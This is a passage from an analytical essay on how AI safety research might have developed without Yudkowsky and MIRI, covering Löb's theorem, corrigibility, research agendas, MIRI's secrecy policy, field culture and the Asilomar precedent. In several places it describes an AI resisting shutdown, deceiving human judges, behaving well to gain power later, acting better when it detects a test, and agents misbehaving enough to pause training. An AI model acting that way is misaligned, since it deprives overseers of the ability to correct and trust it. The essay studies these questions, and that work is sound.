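MIRI's work on self-modifying agents had fewer precedents. Suppose an AI will build a more capable successor only if it can prove that the successor is safe. It can't predict what the successor will do without being equally capable, so it has to accept that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same axioms, the AI would in effect have to prove that its own proofs can be trusted, which a theorem proved by the logician Martin Löb in 1955 rules out. A system that can prove "if I can prove P, then P is true" can already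 prove P. If it could prove that conditional for every statement P, it could therefore prove every statement, including that 1 equals 2. The AI could avoid this by trusting only successors with weaker axioms, but then each generation could prove less than the one before.

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who wanted more capable machines, described one that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the change is useful. Without MIRI, a logician might have noticed the difficulty with successors as a curiosity, but I doubt that anyone would have spent years on it. Deep learning systems don't choose their actions by proving theorems, so once they dominated AI, even fewer people would have had a reason to study the problem.

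MIRI's third choice was corrigibility, or an AI's acceptance of correction. Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong wrote the main paper, "Corrigibility" (2015), which appears among the companion papers in MIRI's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. One idea is to reward the AI for being switched off. If it expects a reward of 10 from continuing and gets 8 for stopping, it resists. If it gets 12, it presses the off button itself. At exactly 10 it is indifferent, which is safer, but it then has no reason to repair a broken button or to give its successors one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues started from this result and tried to improve on indifference by making the robot uncertain.

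Somebody would probably have come up with the idea of corrigibility without Yudkowsky, though perhaps a few years later and under another name. Omohundro explained in 2008 why a chess robot would resist being switched off, and Armstrong wrote about indifference at Bostrom's institute in 2010.

### Two lists from one winter

MIRI announced its agenda on 23 December 2014. Within weeks, Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark had the research priorities that accompanied the Puerto Rico open letter. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) treats the two as related agendas. They overlap less than that suggests:

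| Problem | The 2015 priorities | MIRI's agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs, legal liability, privacy, weapons | Much of the short-term half | Absent |
| Proving that software meets its requirements | A major topic, from operating systems to learning agents | Mainly for agents that build or become smarter ones |
| Agents that modify themselves | One long-term topic, citing MIRI | Central |
| Decision theory and reasoning about unproved mathematics | Some of several open problems, citing MIRI and academics | Central |
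| Learning what people want | Inferring preferences from behaviour, among other methods | A main heading |
| Accepting correction | Handing control of a car back to its driver; later, corrigible systems, citing MIRI | A main heading |
| Hackers, and containing a dangerous AI | A topic in both halves | Not a main heading |

More than 8,000 people had signed in support of the priorities document by the time it appeared in a journal, and almost any of them could have found something in it to work on, whereas MIRI's agenda suited a few mathematicians. But academics did not develop the long-term half of the priorities document independently. It cites at least eight works by MIRI's researchers, as well as work by Bostrom and Omohundro. Dewey worked at Bostrom's institute, and Muehlhauser, who was running MIRI when the document was drafted, commented on it.

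Without the material from MIRI or Bostrom, the short-term half would be almost unchanged. The long-term half would still include verification, Russell's work on learning preferences, older research on how to reason with limited computing power, and the AAAI panel's request for a better definition of "intelligence explosion". It would lose the problem of trusting a successor and most of its material on resisting shutdown. An academic founder could have added these topics later, but there is no sign in the documents that academics were already studying them under other names.

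Neither list had much on conflict between people. *ARCHES* points out that MIRI's agenda doesn't directly address systems that serve several people. Academics had suitable tools for this. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) imagine a robot that learns from many people who want different things. Some might exaggerate their preferences to get a larger share of its help, just as voters sometimes vote for a candidate who isn't their favourite. Theorems in voting theory imply that no method can rule this out in general, so Fickinger and colleagues studied cases where people lose something by misleading the robot. A field led by economists and political scientists would probably have studied this problem before it studied the risk of extinction.

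### What reaches the journals

*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a systematic review by Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, sorted 383 papers on AI safety, most of them peer-reviewed, by the risks they address and the methods they use. It found a large body of practical work on existing systems. Prominent topics included adversarial robustness (resisting inputs designed to fool a system) and interpretability (finding out how a system reaches its outputs). Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh concluded that AI safety continues older work on the safety of machines and software, and that people shouldn't treat it as mainly about extinction.

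The review is good evidence that a field without Yudkowsky would have had plenty to study, but weaker evidence about what that field would have neglected. A search for peer-reviewed papers misses most of MIRI's work, much of which appeared as technical reports or forum posts, so the review was likely to find little on MIRI's subjects. Academics may also have avoided studying takeover because other people were already doing so. All 383 papers come from a world in which donors and conferences had helped make "AI safety" a respectable label. Without that label, some of the same researchers would have called their work "reliability" or "robustness" and had less reason to read one another's papers.

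### Better ideas, or easier ones?

The commenter who guessed that AI safety would be "somewhat but not incredibly different" without Yudkowsky also guessed that the field's ideas would now be better. The commenter thinks Yudkowsky's most original ideas haven't aged well.

A clear advantage of academic work is that people can find out when it is wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their claim about teaching on 500 simulated sets of preferences and found that instructive demonstrations beat expert ones on every measure. Laidlaw and colleagues could see that their first method built almost nothing. By contrast, no experiment in 2014 could have shown whether MIRI's theorem about successors has any bearing on real AI.

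A field based in universities would also have had many more researchers, as the hundreds of applications for the 2015 grants suggest. Dewey later advised Open Philanthropy, and in 2017 one of his reasons for not giving MIRI more money was that agent foundations had little support among AI researchers, so most of them would evidently have chosen to study something else.

MIRI itself moved towards machine learning when it announced, in *New paper* (2016), that it would spend about half its time on a new agenda for the subject. The agenda covered eight research areas, many of which already interested the larger machine learning community (Taylor, 2016). MIRI acknowledged a fair bit of overlap with "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which engineers had written that year. A field begun by engineers might have studied these problems sooner.

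An engineer starting the field in 2000 would have based safety research on the AI of the time, and much of that work would have been obsolete after 2012. Weld and Etzioni's rules for software agents, for example, assumed that a program plans with explicit descriptions of files and actions, which is not how a neural network works. MIRI's theorems at least didn't depend on any particular kind of software. Early contact with machine learning would therefore have been an advantage mostly for a field that started after about 2012.

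Richard Ngo, who thinks safety researchers have done too much to speed up AI, defends MIRI's approach. He argues that we can learn little about a superintelligence from work on today's systems, because engineering fixes rarely carry over to very different machines. Scientific theories sometimes carry over, as Newton's laws do to planets he never saw. If the hardest problem is to control something that has never existed, then researchers who study only what they can test will always be working on an easier one. Ngo now works on agent foundations, so he has a reason to favor this conclusion, but he dismissed the subject for his first five years in AI safety.

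A mathematician who produced one of the early results in agent foundations disagreed with him. The mathematician loves the subject but sees little connection between it and the AI systems companies are now building. Another critic replied that engineers had steam engines for more than a century before anyone had a theory of heat. Someone else answered that James Watt's improved engine owed a good deal to the experiments of his friend Joseph Black, who had discovered that boiling water absorbs heat without getting hotter. Black was an experimenter who needed real steam to study, rather than an engineer patching a machine or a theorist working from first principles.

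Engineers have since treated deception similarly. Programs in digital evolution had played dead during tests long before 2016, and Laidlaw and colleagues now treat a chatbot's incentive to fool its human judges as an ordinary defect of RLHF. Academics would have studied this kind of deception without MIRI's help once they had systems that did it. But few would have asked beforehand whether a system might behave well for years to gain power later. A university department can pay someone to think about a machine that doesn't exist, as it pays logicians and cosmologists, but in 2000 someone would first have had to persuade the department that the question was worth funding.

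## How would its culture and strategy have differed?

If AI safety had started in universities, its researchers would work differently as well as study different things. Many of them now publish on internet forums, take an unusual interest in how to reason well, rely on private donations and often discuss extinction, and some have kept their results secret. Critics often blame Yudkowsky for these habits, but any of them could also come from the wider community of rationalists and effective altruists, or from the subject itself. Professors and engineers would also have acquired any habit that comes from the subject.

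### Forums, rationality, donors and extinction

Safety researchers avoid journals partly because AI changes so fast. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper. Machine learning researchers with no interest in superintelligence also post their papers online before peer review. The hurry therefore comes from the subject, so a safety field based in universities would probably have been in the same hurry.

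It would not have used LessWrong, though. In 2023 David Krueger, Bengio's former student, reported that safety researchers outside universities had given him three reasons for not publishing in the usual places: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write such papers, and they were too busy. The first two reasons describe people who already had their own place to exchange ideas, LessWrong, which Yudkowsky founded.

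The interest in rationality comes even more clearly from Yudkowsky. GiveWell's 2011 notes on the Singularity Institute describe an idea for a panel of experts to interpret the research on diet, partly to show that making sense of the world is a skill. A computer science department would hardly have considered this AI research. Forecasting has a more mixed origin. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) calls it a common feature of AI safety research, and anyone who studies a future danger needs some idea of when it will arrive.

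The field would have needed private money in almost any version of history. According to Transformer, American government agencies still have little interest in alignment research, while Coefficient Giving, Transformer's main funder, has spent more than $205 million on work related to advanced AI since January 2024. A professor who asked for public money in 2000 would have done no better. But the donors would not have had to belong to the same movement as the researchers, or be their friends and housemates.

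Warnings of AI catastrophe long predate Yudkowsky. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes Wiener's 1960 warning that the catastrophe of machine dominance "comes nearer and nearer" as machines improve, and treats existential risk as inherent in how people think about AI. This tendency explains why the idea keeps coming back, but not why a field organised around it. The AAAI panel, for example, preferred to reassure the public. The idea became prominent mainly because of Yudkowsky and Bostrom.

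### "Nondisclosed-by-default"

In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most new results to itself unless it had a particular reason to release them. Nate Soares, then its executive director, explained in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that he feared a theory of how to make AI safe might also help people make it more powerful.

Soares compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic carries a lower and an upper bound through a calculation, so the user knows how large the error can be. For example, if the side of a square is between 2.9 and 3.1 metres, its area is between 8.41 and 9.61 square metres. The method doesn't make computers faster, so publishing it helps only people who want reliable answers. Probability theory can't recognise a picture of a cat by itself, but it was central to the invention of programs that can. Soares did not know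 whether MIRI's results would be more like interval arithmetic or probability theory.

He also reported that researchers thought more freely when their work stayed private, because they no longer had to ask whether an idea was dangerous before pursuing it. He admitted that the policy would make it harder to work with outsiders who studied the same problems. A reader of *On MIRI's new research directions* thought secrecy was sensible for research but very bad for building a field. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, told Axios in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) that the experiment would at least produce data on the consequences of such a step.

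MIRI's unpublished research has produced very little, since nobody outside MIRI can judge the results. Its leaders had lost confidence in their research by 2020, but they might have failed just as badly if they had published it.

Groups other than MIRI have also worried about dangerous knowledge. American physicists agreed in 1940 to withhold papers on nuclear fission, and OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that it expected safety concerns to reduce its publishing. But only an organisation whose donors don't judge it by its publications can make secrecy the default. A young professor who published nothing for four years would probably lose her job, so academics would more likely have withheld a few alarming results, case by case.

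Engineers at companies would have worked in secrecy even without Yudkowsky, though for less admirable reasons. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed papers before release, and that most of their comments were about appearances. He said researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to get permission to publish.

### Seventeen experts on their own mistakes

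For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts on behalf of the research organisation FAR.AI between March 2023 and February 2024. He chose them for their seniority, their varied views and backgrounds, and how easily he could reach them. Among other questions, he asked whether the AI safety community had made any big mistakes.

Nine complained that the community relied too much on abstract arguments, especially those in Yudkowsky's Sequences and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Eight found the community too insular. Six criticised how it communicated with the public, five thought the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind was probably bad, and four thought too many members adopted their leaders' opinions. Three said the community had underestimated what the public and governments could do.

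Some of the eight who complained about insularity regretted the lack of contact with universities or the neglect of social science, and others disliked the jargon. Ajeya Cotra objected to secrecy at places like MIRI. She thought secret results were probably not very good, because few people had criticised them and researchers with an impressive result would be tempted to share it.

These numbers are minimums, since McLean did not raise every subject with everyone. He approached several people at MIRI, but none took part, so the organisation that received much of the criticism could not answer it. All 17 participants took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, and the sample did not include anyone whom the culture had driven away.

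Evan Hubinger defended MIRI's theoretical work by pointing out that when MIRI did most of it, researchers had no capable general-purpose models to experiment on. If he is right, the early field was abstract mostly because of when it started, and professors studying superintelligence in 2005 would also have done abstract work.

The neglect of policy is easier to trace to the founders. Jamie Bernardi blamed rationalists' general mistrust of governments, which fits the minus sign Yudkowsky put beside regulation in 2001. Holly Elmore suspected that people wanted to believe the best way to save the world was the technical work they already enjoyed, though that explanation would apply just as well to computer science professors. The neglect also affected whom the field hired. When MIRI turned towards policy and outreach, a reader of *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* (2024) wondered whether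 staff recruited for their technical knowledge could make the change.

### Safety and ethics

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) examined how the community forms and spreads its beliefs by looking at its forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one "epistemic community", whose members share moral values and ways of producing knowledge. They imagine, for example, a student who reads *Superintelligence* in a university club, takes a job building language models, and spends her evenings reading about safety on the community's forums.

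The study was not designed to compare this community with others, so it can't show whether the members are unusually close. Economists also read one another's work, hire one another's students and advise governments. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on the study to describe a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and proposes requiring researchers to share their materials publicly. Universities already have similar rules, though they don't always enforce them.

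Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate AI safety research is from AI ethics research, which deals with present harms such as biased software. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. After a language model removed irrelevant papers, 6,442 remained. They then looked at who wrote papers with whom.

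They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. If two groups of about these sizes had chosen partners at random, the figure would have been about 50%. They also looked for chains of co-authors linking each safety researcher to each ethics researcher. Chains of up to five steps connected 16.9% of these pairs, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels.

The division is real, but the first figure makes it look tidier than it is, since about half of the authors with two or more papers had used keywords from both lists. The study also leaves out forum posts, where the two groups may be further apart. It doesn't compare this division with one between any other pair of subjects, and people who work on speech recognition and those who work on computer vision probably also write mostly with others in their own field.

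Roytburg and Miller identify two arguments behind the split. Ethics researchers say that talk of extinction takes money and attention from people whom AI is already harming. Engineers say that demands for justice are often too vague to build into software. The engineers' complaint would exist without Yudkowsky, but the ethics researchers' complaint depends on somebody having made extinction the priority.

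An academic founder might have avoided part of the quarrel by defining the field more broadly. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider defining AI safety as any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, which would include correcting biased loan software. They argue that this definition conflicts with how people in the field use the term. Russell and his co-authors came closer to the broad definition in their 2015 priorities, which covered privacy and unemployment as well as superintelligence. With a founder like Russell, the two groups would probably have shared more conferences and competed for the same grants.

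### "Just go do it"

Yudkowsky's strategy was even less academic than his publishing habits. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the Singularity Institute's official purpose from 2000 to 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Muehlhauser wrote in MIRI's *Friendly AI research as effective altruism* (2013) that Yudkowsky usually expected MIRI, or something equivalent, to build this AI. Muehlhauser was less sure that MIRI should try. In early 2013 they compromised on a mission of ensuring that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact.

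That October the two men discussed the plan with Holden Karnofsky and two Stanford researchers, computer science student Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, whom MIRI (2014) lists as a biophysics post-doc. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Yudkowsky says that civilisation did not seem to be dealing with the problem, so MIRI's mission was "just go do it". He did not think the work had to happen in MIRI's basement. But he had never had much hope of taking safety results to a careless project that was about to destroy the world, because its builders would have needed to design for safety from the beginning.

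Amodei asked whether using a neural network for vision, bought from Google, would be enough to make a Friendly AI unsafe. Yudkowsky was fairly relaxed about parts that only perceive the world, but he worried about parts that could rewrite the system, since one mistake there might permanently change its goals. Steinhardt thought that with more technical research, developers could add safety later in the process.

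Wei Dai, in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, argues that the plan for a small team to build Friendly AI was bad even if alignment had turned out to be easy. The team could never be confident enough that it had found every hidden flaw, so a careful team would never launch the machine, making the plan pointless, and launching it anyway would be reckless. Success would also have given a few people enormous power that most of the world would not have trusted them with. Dai, who had objected to the plan since 2004, thinks it encouraged DeepMind and OpenAI to join a race and made it harder for people who wanted a pause to get attention.

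Others in the discussion disagreed. One doubted that Demis Hassabis founded DeepMind to beat MIRI, because Hassabis probably expected MIRI to fail. This participant thought Yudkowsky's publicity had done more to speed up AI than his plan had. Another, who had spent several hours a week with MIRI's researchers for about a decade, remembered their strategy as solving technical problems, building a public field and helping decision-makers think clearly. The early documents clearly show a plan to build Friendly AI, but it is uncertain how much that plan mattered after about 2013.

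An academic founder would be unlikely to have proposed such a plan, because professors publish results for anyone to use, an approach Yudkowsky had little hope for. A company could have proposed one, since anyone who believes that somebody will soon build a dangerous machine can conclude that careful people should build it first. Altman reasoned much like this in his 2015 email about Google.

### What the biologists did

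Molecular biologists had tried another strategy, a voluntary pause. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. Biologists appear to have respected the pause.

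In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar and agreed to replace the pause with rules. Low-risk experiments needed only ordinary precautions. Riskier ones needed more secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and scientists would still put off the most dangerous ones. The following year the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of such research, issued guidelines for the laboratories it paid. It relaxed the guidelines over the next few years as biologists learned that most experiments were safer than they had feared. By 1982 a company was selling human insulin made by bacteria.

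Asilomar's organisers left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda, and they did not win everyone's trust. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped some of the experiments at Harvard for several months while residents examined the risks.

AI companies would find a similar agreement much harder. The biologists' pause lasted about seven months and came before there was much of a biotechnology industry, and most of them depended on public grants. AI companies pay for their own research, and each may lose customers if it stops first. The biologists could also do many of their experiments just as well with weakened bacteria, whereas customers want AI to be as capable as possible. AI is also harder to test for safety, because a model may behave better when it detects a test.

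The biologists also had leaders who believed in the danger. The AAAI panel that met at Asilomar 34 years later had plenty of prestige but lacked that belief. If AI safety had begun in academia, it could therefore have produced a similar conference on AI only after the academics had become worried.

### Would professors have done better?

The case for an academic origin is mainly about trust. According to Transformer, most American adults are confident that scientists act in the public interest. Yet for years most academics saw alignment research as "very fringe", in Krueger's words. The Harvard researcher Naomi Saphra compares their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Respected professors could have approached governments a decade earlier without that reputation. They might also have found more allies. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs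 normies* suggests that a technical community focused on extinction raised the alarm before it had built a broad coalition.

But professors would have had to be willing to speak. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) describes the safety cultures of established engineering fields such as bridge building, which give engineers agreed rules for making decisions under uncertainty and discourage discussions that never reach a practical question. This works well for people who have built thousands of bridges, but in 2000 it would have discouraged anyone from spending years on a machine that nobody knew how to build. In some safety cultures, people also care more about avoiding lawsuits than about preventing harm.

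A good safety culture can protect people who raise unwelcome objections. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of a junior pilot who overrides a senior one. But both pilots already agree that a crash is possible. A graduate student who told her professors in 2000 that success in AI might kill everyone could not have appealed to a similar agreement.

Academics would also have come to depend on industry. Universities can't afford to train the largest models, and Krueger says many researchers feel they have to join a company to work on them. A professor who needs a company's models has some reason to avoid calling its whole business a threat to humanity.

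Each verdict is more convincing for a different period. Before about 2012, few professors would have mentioned the worst outcomes, so an academic field would probably have been respectable but contained little discussion of them. Once leading scientists were worried, their credentials helped far more than LessWrong could have.

### Slowing down from the inside

By 2026, people inside the companies were saying much of what only outsiders had said before. NDTV reported in September that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone. On 12 September Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of development, and international cooperation. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to having the independent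 evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

This doesn't prove that insiders would have reached the same strategy on their own. Amodei had been questioning Yudkowsky about Friendly AI 13 years earlier, and Altman had read Bostrom before he founded OpenAI. Mark Zuckerberg is a useful comparison because his company, Meta, has weaker ties to this history. ETV Bharat reported that he implied there was no need for an industry-wide slowdown, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. One comparison can't settle the question, especially since companies that are ahead lose less from a slowdown than those trying to catch up.

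Insiders and outsiders also ask for different things. Amodei's proposals would let Anthropic stay in business, whereas Yudkowsky's worldwide halt would close the most valuable part of the company. It is easier for an outsider to ask for a halt, but a chief executive has the power to stop a training run. The 2023 open letter calling for a pause did not bring one about, but OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026 after its own agents misbehaved.

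Biologists started their pause from within the profession, but even Berg needed prompting from another biologist. In 1971 he was planning to put DNA from a tumour virus into bacteria that can live in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a younger biologist at another laboratory, heard about it and telephoned to object, and Berg eventually postponed the experiment. Pollack could say exactly which virus and bacterium worried him. Nobody could have made such a call about AI in 2000, because there was no dangerous program to object to.
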